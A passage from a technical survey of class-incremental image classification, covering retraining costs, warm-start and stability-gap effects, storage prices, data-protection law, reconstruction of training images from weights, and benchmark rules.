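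Shorter training and leaving out uninformative images both reduce all the figures in proportion. Wilson and colleagues cite results in which careful selection removed 25% to 30% of ImageNet without reducing accuracy. This reduces the computation for each retraining but doesn't change the ratios of 5.5 and 50.5. Choosing the images also takes computation, and of ten selection methods that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, only one came with a measurement of the energy it saved.

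### Large vision networks

*DINOv3* (2025) reports training a much larger network, a vision transformer from Meta with 7 billion weights. One run took 61,440 GPU-hours on H100s and used 47 MWh of electricity, about 400 times the energy of the ResNet-50 run. At $4 per GPU-hour, the run would cost roughly $250,000. If the data arrived in ten equal parts and the network were retrained on all the data so far after each one, the total would be about $1.4 million and 260 MWh.

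A mid-sized vision transformer is considerably cheaper to train. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) reports 5,763 A100 hours and about 2,650 kWh for training one. At the A100 price above, those hours would cost $23,000.

Developing such a network takes far more computation than its final training run. The whole DINOv3 project used about 9 million GPU-hours, nearly 150 times as many as the final run, and the project behind the mid-sized network used 650 times as many as that network's final run. Retraining later would not repeat most of that research, but if the new data require a new search for good training settings, one update can take several runs.

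Both networks learn general features from images without labels, so a user can add a class without retraining them. Keeping the features and training a new output layer may be enough. In a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the output layer performs only about 2 million of the 4 billion operations per image. If the features of all the old images are already stored, retraining the output layer on every class takes about two thousand times less computation per pass than retraining the whole network. Almost all the computation in full retraining therefore goes to the feature extractor, which needs retraining only when its existing features are not good enough for the new classes.

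### How long a new class has to wait

The classifier can't recognise the new class until training is over. Spreading the work over more GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The mid-sized transformer took 180 hours, more than a week, on 32 GPUs and would have taken eight months on one.

For many small applications, retraining on all the data is quick and uses little energy. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a classifier for British wildlife cameras that starts from the pretrained model DINOv2. Training it on all the labelled images took 44 minutes and 0.19 kWh of GPU energy. It needed only 3.8 GB of GPU memory, so an ordinary consumer graphics card would probably be enough. Someone who adds new species to such a classifier once a year has no computational reason to avoid retraining.

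The same experiment shows that the formula can overestimate the extra computation. Training on a tenth of the images took 22 minutes, half as long as training on all of them, because the smaller set needed more passes and each pass included a fixed amount of checking and saving. If training time rises linearly between these two points, retraining after each of ten equal additions takes 330 minutes in total. Ten runs, each on a tenth of the data, take 220 minutes in total, so the ratio is 1.5, compared with the formula's 5.5.

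Adapting a pretrained network is fairly cheap, even on all of ImageNet. *CanViT* (2026) reports one such run that took under 15 hours on four of Google's TPU chips. The full set of experiments used 1,318 chip-hours and cost less than $800, so this run cost about $36 at most. That price was for spot capacity, which the provider sells at a discount and can withdraw at any time. These figures exclude pretraining, which the original network's developers had already paid for.

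Some industrial users can't wait even an hour, or have no GPU on site. A camera on a production line may have to learn a new type of defect as soon as it appears. *Newest features of HALCON 25.11* describes a tool for such cases that MVTec added to its commercial image-processing software in November 2025. The tool starts from networks MVTec pretrained on industrial images, and it can add or refine classes directly on a smart camera without full retraining. According to an MVTec press release (2025), five to ten images are usually enough, and the tool can run on a standard processor instead of a GPU.

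These claims are plausible if the software leaves the feature extractor unchanged. Computing the features of ten images with a network the size of a ResNet-50 takes about 40 billion operations, which is little work for an ordinary processor. The company's description omits the method, the update times and any comparison with the accuracy of full retraining. It does suggest that some customers find retraining inconvenient enough to pay for an alternative.

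### The warm-start problem

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) showed that retraining on all the data takes less computation when it continues from the old network, but that the resulting network is often less accurate than one trained from random weights. The saving arises because a network that already recognises ninety classes should need fewer passes over the data to learn ten more.

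They trained a ResNet-18 on a random half of a dataset until it fitted those images, and then on the whole dataset. For comparison, they trained another network on the whole dataset from random weights. Using Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, they measured these accuracies on images held out from training:

| Dataset | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
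| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Forgetting can't explain the drop in accuracy, because the second stage used all the old images and introduced no new classes. The warm-started network fitted its training images as well as the other network did, but it did worse on images it had never seen. In another experiment, CIFAR-10 images arrived 1,000 at a time, and the gap between the two approaches widened as the data accumulated.

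Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate (the size of the training steps). Some warm-started networks matched the accuracy of a fresh one, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights correlated little with their starting weights, so the training had apparently erased most of the earlier solution. Stopping the first stage early didn't help much, since a few passes over half the data were enough to lower the final accuracy.

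One likely cause is an imbalance in the gradients. The network already classifies the old images with high confidence, so they produce small gradients, and the new images dominate the early steps. The remedy that Ash and Adams propose, shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a constant below one and adds a little random noise:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

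In a simple ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms, multiplying the weights by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 multiplies every logit by $\lambda^L$. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the network becomes less confident. Suppose a three-layer network gives a fox photograph logits of 5 for fox and 0 for badger. Its probability for fox is 0.993, so the gradient on the fox logit has a size of only 0.007. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the logits become 1.08 and 0, and the probability drops to 0.75. The network still classifies the photograph correctly, but the gradient grows to 0.25, almost 40 times its earlier size, so the photograph has more influence on the next training step.

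In the experiment with 1,000 images at a time, shrinking by a factor of 0.6 gave the same accuracy as training from scratch and was much faster.

### Loss of plasticity over many tasks

Ash and Adams used a constant learning rate and no data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping and flipping), which kept all their accuracies low. Poor training might therefore have caused the problem. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024) found a similar problem with a much better training procedure.

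In one experiment, researchers taught a ResNet-18 the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, always training on all the old images too. After each addition, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes, so the growing number of possible answers affected both equally. The continued network was more accurate at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

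Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. In the continued network, a growing number of units rarely responded to any image, and the rest became less varied. Shrink and perturb reduced the loss, and a method that keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values eliminated it.

A warm start may thus help for the first few updates but hurt later. In the running example, Masana and colleagues started each stage from the previous stage's network, which may have made their joint-training result of 66.3% slightly lower than it would have been with training from scratch on all hundred classes.

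### How much computation an old network can save

Verwimp and colleagues asked how quickly an old network can reach the accuracy of retraining from scratch when all the old images are available. Their main test starts with a ResNet-18 that has learned 70 classes of CIFAR-100 and adds the other 30. They count training steps, each of which costs the same, and define the speed-up as

$$\frac{\text{steps that training from scratch needs to reach its best accuracy}}{\text{steps that the other method needs to reach that same accuracy}}$$

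The cost of training the old network doesn't count, because its owner has already paid it.

Training from scratch reached 65.9%. Simply continuing from the old network reached 65.3%, so it had no speed-up to report. Verwimp and colleagues then changed four parts of the procedure:

- They applied shrink and perturb to the old weights before training.
- They added a penalty, $\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, that pulls the weights towards the random values $\theta_0$ the network had before any training.
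- They used the easiest and the hardest tenth of the old images only a tenth as often as the rest. The easiest have nothing left to teach the network, and it never learns the hardest.
- They reduced the learning rate to its minimum in a quarter of the usual number of steps.

The baseline for every speed-up in this table is plain training from scratch, without any of the changes.

| Method | Best accuracy | Speed-up |
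|---|---|---|
| Plain training from scratch | 65.9% | 1.00 |
| Old network, no changes | 65.3% | Target not reached |
| Old network, shrink and perturb | 66.4% | 1.20 |
| Old network, penalty | 68.6% | 1.66 |
| Old network, image selection | 66.7% | 1.31 |
| Old network, shorter schedule | 64.2% | Target not reached |
| Old network, first three changes | 69.5% | 1.84 |
| Old network, all four changes | 68.3% | 5.32 |
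| From scratch, first three changes | 68.3% | 1.52 |
| From scratch, all four changes | 63.7% | Target not reached |

Most of the gain comes from the shorter schedule, which works only together with the other changes. A quarter of the training time is enough when training continues from the old network, but not when it starts from random weights.

The speed-up of 5.32 is somewhat high, because the penalty also improves training from scratch. Against a baseline that includes the penalty and reaches 67.9%, the speed-up from all four changes is 4.34. The reduction claimed in the study's abstract is up to 2.7 times, and its opening figure shows 2.7 for this same split of 70 and 30 classes, relative to a network trained from random weights. No table entry for the split matches that value, and the closest is 2.56, for a schedule half as long as usual, measured against the baseline with the penalty.

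Part of the saving doesn't require an old network. A network trained from scratch on a schedule half the usual length reached 67.1%, more than the plain baseline reached on the full schedule. A fair estimate of what the old network contributes should therefore use the stronger baseline.

On other datasets, a half-length schedule gave speed-ups of 2.24 to 3.09 over plain training from scratch. The speed-up was larger when old classes made up more of the total. With 90 old classes and 10 new ones, the quarter-length schedule gave a speed-up of 4.47 over the stronger baseline, but with 30 old and 70 new it never reached the target. An operator has to choose the schedule's length in advance, and if it is too short, the run is wasted.

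A constant speed-up reduces the computation needed for a long sequence, but the total still grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. With ten tasks and a speed-up of 5.32 after the first, the total falls from 55 task-loads to about 11, close to the 10 needed to train on each task once. With a hundred tasks, it falls from 5,050 to about 950, more than nine times the 100 needed to train on each task once. To keep this ratio from growing, the speed-up would have to increase in proportion to the number of tasks. The speed-up did increase when Verwimp and colleagues started with 50 classes and added five at a time, but they made only ten additions, too few to establish how long the increase continues. Their test also does not rule out the slow loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues observed over 20 stages.

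Developers of much larger models already train new versions starting from old ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), about a family of language models that now also accept other kinds of input, estimates 1.1 GWh for continued pretraining, compared with about 5 GWh for training the previous version from scratch. The ratio of these figures isn't a true speed-up, because the 5 GWh is for the older version, not for training the new one from scratch.

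### The temporary drop in old-class accuracy

Another disadvantage of continuing from an old network is that accuracy on the old classes drops sharply when a new task begins and then only partly recovers. Researchers overlooked this for years because they tested networks only at the end of each task. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) found the drop by testing after every training step, and named it the stability gap.

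To measure it, they take the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any step since the network learned it, and average over those tasks:

$$\text{minimum accuracy} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\;\min_{n}\;A_i(n)$$

Here $A_i(n)$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after training step $n$. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes split into 20 tasks, with replay from a limited store of old images. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%, but its minimum accuracy was 0.5%, so at some point it had lost nearly all its accuracy on almost every old task. Testing only every 1,000 steps missed the lowest points and gave a minimum of 3.6%.

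Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, found the same drop with all the old images in the training set, so a shortage of old images does not seem to be the reason. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, joint training that continued from the previous network ended at 32.2% accuracy, with a minimum of 22.5%. Without a temporary drop, accuracy on the old tasks should be lowest near the end, when there are the most classes to choose from, so the minimum should be close to the final figure. The final figure is well below the one in the running example because they used a small network, about ten passes per task and no augmentation.

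The two-weight example from the discussion of weight drift shows how this can happen. Joint training includes the old data from the start, but at the starting point $(1,1)$ the old loss has a gradient of zero, so only the new loss determines the first step. With a step size of 0.15, both weights fall to 0.7 and the old loss rises from 0 to 0.45. The old loss now has a nonzero gradient, and the next step moves the sensitive weight $a$ back to 0.94, which lowers the old loss to 0.03. Training eventually settles near $(0.98, -0.80)$, with an old loss of 0.16.

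With very small steps, the old loss in this example never exceeds its final value. Real networks have more complicated losses, but other research suggests that a path along which the old loss stays low usually connects their old and new solutions too. Hess and colleagues therefore argue that the problem is the route gradient descent takes, not the loss it minimises. Verwimp and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When they continued training without changes, the new images at first had much larger gradients than the old ones, but the difference vanished after about 100 of some 40,000 steps.

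The size of the drop depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) compared four optimisers on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, keeping all old images.

| Optimiser | Final accuracy | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 89.4% | 52.8% |
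| Adam | 90.3% | 63.5% |
| Plain gradient descent | 89.5% | 68.7% |
| Their own method | 90.6% | 79.5% |

Training with momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one, reached the same final accuracy as plain gradient descent, but accuracy fell 16 points lower during training. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues attribute this to overshooting when the data suddenly change. Their method temporarily strengthens the signals within the network while its predictions are uncertain. The drop in accuracy was usually largest at the first change of task, when two new classes double the total number of classes, and smaller when the new classes made up less of the data.

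*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites work that found the drop even when every task's images came from the same distribution. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports the drop under joint training in reinforcement learning. But Hess and colleagues saw no clear drop on CIFAR-100 when the network made only one pass over each task's images.

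If the network has to relearn what it has just lost, preventing the drop might also save computation. Hess and colleagues tested this by altering any training step that conflicted with the gradients of the old tasks. On CIFAR-100, one version made almost no difference to joint training, and another roughly halved joint training's final accuracy, to 16.5%. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead introduces the new task by gradually changing the weighting of new and replayed images, which made the drop on CIFAR-10 much smaller than an abrupt switch did.

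The drop matters most for a system that has to keep classifying images while it learns. Other systems can keep using the old network until the new one has recovered, but they can't recognize the new classes until then.

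## Why the old images may be unavailable

Starting from the old network can reduce the computation needed for retraining several-fold, but retraining on all the data still requires the old images. An organisation may lack the space or the right to keep them, may have lost them, or may never have had them. An organisation that is short of space can still keep some old images, whereas a deletion rule may leave it with none.

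### How large the datasets are

An uncompressed CIFAR-100 image takes up 3,072 bytes, because it has 32 by 32 pixels and each pixel has three one-byte colour values. The 50,000 training images therefore take up 154 MB. A store of 2,000 exemplars takes up 6 MB. This is about three times as much as the ResNet-32, whose roughly 460,000 weights fit into less than 2 MB.

The training images of the standard 1,000-class ImageNet take up about 138 GB as compressed files, or 108 KB per photograph. ImageNet-21k, the larger collection it comes from, has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. In their study of faster retraining, Verwimp and colleagues give its size as 1.13 TB, but their storage price of $30.13 a month at 2.3 cents per gigabyte implies 1.31 TB, so two digits were probably swapped. At either size, the whole collection fits on one ordinary hard disk.

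Small devices have far less room. *AHC* (2026), a paper on object detection on microcontrollers, assumes that replay memory is typically under 100 KB and fills it with compressed features instead of photographs. The table compares this budget with the built-in storage of a small microcontroller board, a programmable camera and a computer for robots.

| Storage | Size | CIFAR-100 images that fit | ImageNet photographs that fit |
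|---|---|---|---|
| Replay budget in *AHC* | 100 KB | 32 | 0 |
| Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense | 1 MB | 325 | 9 |
| OpenMV Cam H7 Plus | 32 MB | 10,400 | 300 |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | All 50,000 | 590,000 of 1.28 million |

The true numbers are lower because the storage must also hold the program and the network. Joint training is impossible on the microcontroller board, even for CIFAR-100. The robot computer could hold hundreds of copies of CIFAR-100, but it could not hold ImageNet.

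Many devices can store old images on a memory card. A wildlife camera normally saves its photographs on one, and a 64 GB card holds more than most such cameras will ever take. Its classifier therefore need not forget earlier classes, such as foxes, for lack of storage.

Reading the images back is harder on a small device than storing them. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of applications, cites an estimate that reading and writing memory can use up to about 99% of the energy on the smallest devices. Training on old images means fetching each of them many times. *Leveraging ECRAM for Edge Continual Learning* (Tasnim, Liu and Cao, 2026) describes a similar problem in vehicles and smart sensors that learn in the field, where moving data between processor and memory wastes energy and time. It proposes computing inside the memory itself, although small errors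 in such hardware can build up during training.

A device could instead send its images to a server, unless the connection is poor, there is too much data to send, or the images should not leave the building.

Storing every image is harder when a camera records continuously than when the dataset has a fixed size. At 30 frames a second and 100 KB per frame, a robot fills 64 GB in about six hours and a terabyte in less than four days. Video compression would make the storage last considerably longer, but keeping every frame is still unrealistic. Most frames add little to the ones before them, so an operator can usually keep a good sample instead.

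The same difficulty arises in industry, outside image classification. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) tested a method on sensor readings from a high-volume machining process at the engineering company Bosch. They write that storing the full history for retraining is often infeasible because of data volume, governance and the limits of existing systems. Only the first of these reasons concerns storage space.

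### When keeping no images takes more space

Limited storage is also a weak reason to use methods that keep no images, because these methods have to store something else, such as a copy of the old network or the importance of each weight. Some store statistics of each class's features, and these statistics can be surprisingly large.

*WiMoT* (2026), a method that recognises activities from Wi-Fi signals without storing any samples, gives an unusually full account of its memory. On three datasets its class statistics take 18, 54 and 108 MiB. The stored samples of the ordinary replay methods it competes with take 8.9, 1.3 and 1.6 MiB. Nearly all of the difference comes from covariance matrices, which record how each pair of features varies together. With 512 features in double precision, one such matrix takes

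$$512 \times 512 \times 8 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.1 \text{ MB}$$

The matrix summarizing a class's images takes as much space as 683 raw CIFAR-100 images, more than the 500 training images in the class. Using single precision and storing only half of the symmetric matrix would cut it to about a quarter, which is still the size of 171 images. For large photographs, the matrix takes less space than the class's images, because an uncompressed image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150 KB and the matrix stays the same size.

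### The objection that storage is cheap

On a server, storing old images costs far less than training on them. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) put a terabyte of cloud storage at less than $25 a month and a machine with eight A100 GPUs at more than $30 an hour, so a month of storage costs about as much as 50 minutes of computation. They conclude that researchers should limit GPU time instead of the number of stored images.

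The gap between storage and computing costs persists at 2026 prices. *Google Cloud GPU rental pricing* (2026), a price comparison page, lists an A100 GPU at $3.67 an hour, or about $29 for eight. Google Cloud itself offers eight for $16 an hour under a scheme called flex-start. Even at that rate, the price of storing a terabyte for a month would pay for little more than an hour and a half on eight GPUs.

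Verwimp and colleagues estimated that hard disks to store ImageNet-21k cost about one-fiftieth as much as training a large vision transformer on it once. At $11 per terabyte, the disk space costs $12 to $14, depending on which figure for the dataset's size is right. They based the training cost on either three and a half days on eight P100 GPUs ($981) or roughly one day on eight A100s ($778).

However, the source they cite for that training time is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and the model in that paper translated text. The time for an actual vision transformer is in Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Training their large model on ImageNet-21k took 230 core-days on Google's TPUv3 chips, or about 30 days on eight cores. A chip has two cores, so this is

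$$\frac{230}{2} \times 24 = 2{,}760 \text{ chip-hours}$$

At $2 per chip-hour, a regular Google price for this hardware, the run costs about $5,500.

| Basis for the training cost | Price of one run | Multiple of the disk price |
|---|---|---|
| Eight P100s for 3.5 days | $981 | 68 to 79 |
| Eight A100s for one day | $778 | 54 to 63 |
| TPUv3 time measured for the vision transformer | $5,520 | 380 to 440 |

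The original estimate was therefore several times too low, and correcting it strengthens the argument. Even with the 70% discount Google has given for capacity it can withdraw at any time, the run would cost more than a hundred times as much as the disk. Cloud storage for the images, at $30 a month, would take 15 years to cost as much as one full-price run.

At these prices, limited storage is not a good reason for most companies and laboratories that train on rented or owned servers to discard old images. Anyone who can pay to retrain on the old images can also pay to store them, and someone who can't afford to retrain on all of them can still store them all and use a fraction in each session. Storage can still be a real limit on a device that has to learn without a server, because it can't use cheap disks elsewhere. Low prices also don't help when the owner isn't allowed to keep the images.

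### What data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to photographs that relate to an identifiable person. These usually include pictures of faces, homes and patients. The regulation doesn't restrict pictures of foxes unless an identifiable person also appears in them.

Two provisions of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can require an organisation to delete training images that contain personal data. Article 5(1)(e), on storage limitation, lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purposes of the processing require. It sets no fixed time limit, and it permits longer storage for scientific research and statistics if there are suitable safeguards. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for instance when they withdraw the consent on which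 the processing relied and no other legal ground remains. This right has exceptions, including one for research that erasure would seriously impair.

*Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco et al., 2019) cites Article 17 of the GDPR as a reason why a learner may have to preserve knowledge from data that disappear. But a request under Article 17 concerns one person's data. If 1% of the people in a collection of face photographs ask for erasure, the other 99% remain, and joint training on their photographs will work about as well as before. Erasure has a greater effect if each person is a separate class, as in face recognition, but then the classifier should no longer recognise the people who asked for it.

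Storage limitation is closer to the situation in class-incremental learning. Suppose a shop deletes its security recordings after 30 days and trains its classifier once a month. All the images from one training session are then gone before the next, as in the strict form of the problem. But how long data may be kept depends on its purpose. A company that collects photographs specifically to train and maintain a classifier can argue that it needs them for as long as it maintains the classifier, though it has to justify this.

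Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues give an example from private homes. They recount a 2022 investigation by *MIT Technology Review* into a robot vacuum cleaner that sent images, some of them sensitive, back to its manufacturer for labelling and training. A research director at the company defended the need for such data on the grounds that homes differ so much. Both the need and the intrusion are real, but learning on the robot itself would reduce the conflict because the images could stay in the home. The number of images the robot could keep would then again depend on its storage capacity.

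### Images in several hospitals

Medical images come under stricter rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or research with legal safeguards. In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule lets a hospital share records without the patient's authorisation once it has de-identified them, for example by removing 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, most dates and full-face photographs. Both laws allow hospitals to share scans under certain conditions, but meeting those conditions is slow, and a hospital that is unsure of its legal position can decline.

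Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared network without sharing their patients' scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati et al., 2022) describes a network trained this way to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, using scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Each hospital trained a copy of the network on its own patients' scans and sent only the changed weights to a central server, which averaged them and returned the result for another round.

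Sharing rules prevented the researchers from pooling the images, but the researchers could still train on all of them. Hospitals that take part at the same time don't face catastrophic forgetting in its usual form, because every round of training includes every hospital's images.

Forgetting returns when hospitals train the network one after another. Sheller and colleagues (2018) compared federated learning with this approach in *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data*, also on brain tumours. Federated learning reached a Dice score of 0.852, against 0.862 for training on pooled scans. (The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted outline and the true one, with 1 for a perfect match.) Training the network at each hospital in turn, either once (which is equivalent to fine-tuning) or in repeated cycles, gave worse results than federated learning.

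The medical argument for class-incremental learning is strongest when hospitals join at different times and the earlier ones can no longer take part. A hospital may have deleted its scans when a study ended, or its permission to use them may have expired. If the earlier hospitals still have their images and are willing to run another round of training, the hospitals can retrain together, though this takes some coordination.

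### Whether the model may outlive the images

The privacy argument holds only if an organisation can delete its images and keep the network it trained on them. Whether the law allows this depends on how much of the images the network still contains.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the regulation, says in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that the authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of either extracting personal data about the people in its training set or obtaining such data through queries. The authorities must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If the model is anonymous, the regulation doesn't apply to it and its owner can keep using it. Otherwise, the owner needs a legal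 basis for keeping the model, much as for keeping the images.

American regulators have also ordered the deletion of models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had kept users' photos after they closed their accounts. The company had to delete these photos and the face recognition models it had developed from its users' pictures. An exemplar-free method would not have helped Everalbum, because the regulator objected to the models as well as the images.

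### Reconstructing images from the weights

A classifier's weights can reveal an image it was trained on. Suppose a very simple classifier has one weight per pixel, all starting at zero, and trains on a single photograph. Each gradient step adds a multiple of the photograph's pixel values to the weights, so displaying the final weights as a picture will show the photograph.

Deep networks mix their training images in a more complicated way, but a related condition can still hold. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) describe it in an earlier paper with the same main title as the Bosch study. When gradient descent trains certain networks for long enough, the weights approach a point that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. There, they are a weighted sum of the gradients of the network's output on its training images:

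$$\theta \approx \sum_{i} \lambda_i \,\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, $x_i$ is a training image and $\lambda_i$ is a coefficient that measures how much that image contributes. Someone who has only the weights can start with random noise in place of the images and adjust the noise and the coefficients until both sides of the equation match. The noise may then turn into the training images.

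In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim and colleagues (2022) claim that a significant fraction of the training set can, in some cases, be recovered in this way from a classifier with two classes. Their main examples were small networks trained on a few hundred images. Janetzky and colleagues describe the result more strongly, crediting Haim and colleagues with showing that the entire training set can be recovered. Buzaglo and colleagues later extended the theory to more classes and other loss functions.

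Large training sets are probably safer because they contain far more unknowns than the weights can determine. The condition supplies one equation per weight, and a CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 unknown pixel values, so the 460,000 weights of a ResNet-32 would be enough to determine about 150 of the 50,000 training images. An attacker might recover more than that, since real photographs are far more predictable than random pixels. The theory also excludes networks with bias terms, which most ResNets have in their normalisation layers. Even so, recovering one recognisable patient or face is enough to make the model a privacy problem.

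Janetzky and colleagues use the reconstruction to reduce forgetting in a method called ReCL. Before each new task, ReCL reconstructs as many images as the earlier tasks contained, assigns them evenly to the old classes and mixes them with the new images for training. They report better accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, including when they combine ReCL with established methods such as elastic weight consolidation. An image can be useful for training without looking much like the original, so better accuracy doesn't prove that ReCL recovers recognisable photographs. But if it does, a company that deleted its customers' pictures for legal reasons would be producing them again from the weights. The method is therefore much better suited to owners who lack storage space than to those who lack permission to keep the images.

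### Further doubts about the privacy argument

Critics of the privacy argument also point out that it is a poor justification for replay, which keeps some of the old images. If a law or company policy requires deleting them, keeping 20 per class violates it just as keeping 500 would. The choice of whose photographs to keep also can't be left to a learning algorithm. iCaRL, for example, chooses exemplars whose average is close to that of the whole class, regardless of whether the people in them have consented. Privacy can justify a small store only if some people have agreed to have their images kept and others haven't.

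Preventing forgetting can also conflict with the right to be forgotten. If a person's photographs must be removed so that they no longer affect the classifier, a method that preserves what the network learned from them works against that purpose. Researchers who study how to remove particular data from a trained network have used catastrophic forgetting as a baseline.

The most reliable way to remove one person's influence from a trained network is to retrain it from scratch without that person's images. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues note that this requires a lot of computation and access to all the previous training data. An organisation that expects removal requests therefore has a reason to keep the remaining images, if it is allowed to. If it deleted everything after training, it would have to rely on approximate methods or discard the network.

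The privacy argument still holds for an owner who must delete every image but may lawfully keep the network. That owner faces the strict form of class-incremental learning. This case is narrower than the field's general appeals to privacy suggest, and it requires methods that store no images and evidence that the weights don't reveal the deleted images.

### Networks released without their training images

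Many people who want to extend a network never had its training images. Lesort and colleagues mention trained models whose original data was discarded or whose current owner no longer has the right to use it. Downloaded models are now the most common example. In 2021, OpenAI released the weights of CLIP, a network that matches images to text, but not the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train it. Meta also released DINOv2, the starting point for the British wildlife classifier, without its 142 million training images.

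Some companies also train on collections that outsiders can't obtain. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used Google's in-house JFT-300M, which has 303 million images in 18,000 classes. Their large vision transformer reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet after training on it, compared with 85.3% after training on the public ImageNet-21k, though the JFT-300M run also used about three times as much computation. *Scaling Vision Transformers* uses up to three billion privately gathered images. At 100 KB each, these would take up about 300 TB, which would fit on disks costing around $3,300 at the price above, so storage capacity has little to do with why outsiders can't train on them.

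How much the missing images matter depends on what the user needs from the network. Someone who uses DINOv2 to classify animals needs good features for animals, which they can check with their labelled photographs, and doesn't need the network to keep producing good features for kitchens. But someone who teaches CLIP to recognise a few industrial parts may also want it to keep recognising everything else, and the original 400 million image-text pairs would be the ideal data for joint training to achieve that. Other data can partly replace them. The German non-profit LAION assembled public collections of captioned images for this kind of training, and the largest, LAION-5B, has more than five billion entries.

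### Withdrawn datasets

Public datasets can disappear too. LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found that it included links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Anyone who needed the collection for retraining had no official access for about eight months, until LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed, fewer than one in a million. Images can also be lost without any announcement, because LAION distributes only links and captions. When a website removes a photograph, people who download the collection later don't get it.

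In 2019, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, many of whom had never agreed to be in it. Copies continued to circulate, so researchers could generally still retrain on the images, but a withdrawal like this makes doing so harder to justify.

CIFAR-100 itself comes from a withdrawn collection. Its creators selected and labelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, which Torralba, Fergus and Freeman had gathered by searching the internet for tens of thousands of English nouns. Prabhu and Birhane's *Large image datasets: A pyrrhic win for computer vision?* (2020) showed that the nouns included racist and sexist slurs and that some images were offensive. Torralba and colleagues took the collection down in June 2020 and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They considered it impossible to check by hand,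 because there were so many images and people often can't recognise what is in a 32-by-32-pixel picture.

Researchers still download all 50,000 training images in the labelled CIFAR-100 subset for their experiments. The learner in these experiments lacks its old images because the benchmark's rules do not allow it to use them. Researchers can therefore train a second network on all the images and measure how much the restriction lowers accuracy, which an organisation that has really lost its images cannot do.

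## The standard experimental settings and the limits they impose

The benchmark rule that withholds old images goes back largely to Rebuffi and colleagues. In 2016 they found no agreed way to test class-incremental learning, so they proposed one alongside their method, iCaRL. Their definition requires a learner to accept classes that arrive at different times, to classify all the classes seen so far, and to keep its computation and memory bounded, or nearly so, as classes accumulate. They included the last requirement to rule out storing every image and retraining on all of them.

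Their benchmark enforces only half of that requirement, because it limits the number of stored images but not computation. On CIFAR-100 the learner may keep 2,000 exemplars, or 4% of the 50,000 training images. On the 1,000-class ImageNet it may keep 20,000, or about 1.6%. Rebuffi and colleagues made 70 passes over the images of each CIFAR-100 task, and Zhou and colleagues made 170 for their 2023 survey.

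iCaRL divides the 2,000 exemplars equally among the classes learned so far and discards some whenever new classes arrive. Other experiments keep 20 exemplars per class. On CIFAR-100 both rules end with 2,000 images, but they differ a lot before that. During the second of ten tasks, the fixed total allows 200 images of each old class, ten times as many as the fixed number per class. *DER* (2021) reports results under both rules, so a reader has to check which one a figure belongs to.

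In their 2023 survey, Zhou and colleagues reject storing a fixed number of images per class as impractical in real systems, because the store grows with every class. That seems too strong. Twenty images take up 61 KB for a CIFAR-100 class and about 2 MB for an ImageNet class, so only a very small device would soon run out of space.

### The settings and the constraints behind them

Researchers have since added other rules, and many experiments combine several of them. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the costs and legal limits described earlier.

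| Setting | What it forbids | Real constraint | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | Keeping more than 2,000 old CIFAR-100 images | A device with little storage | Good for small devices, poor for servers |
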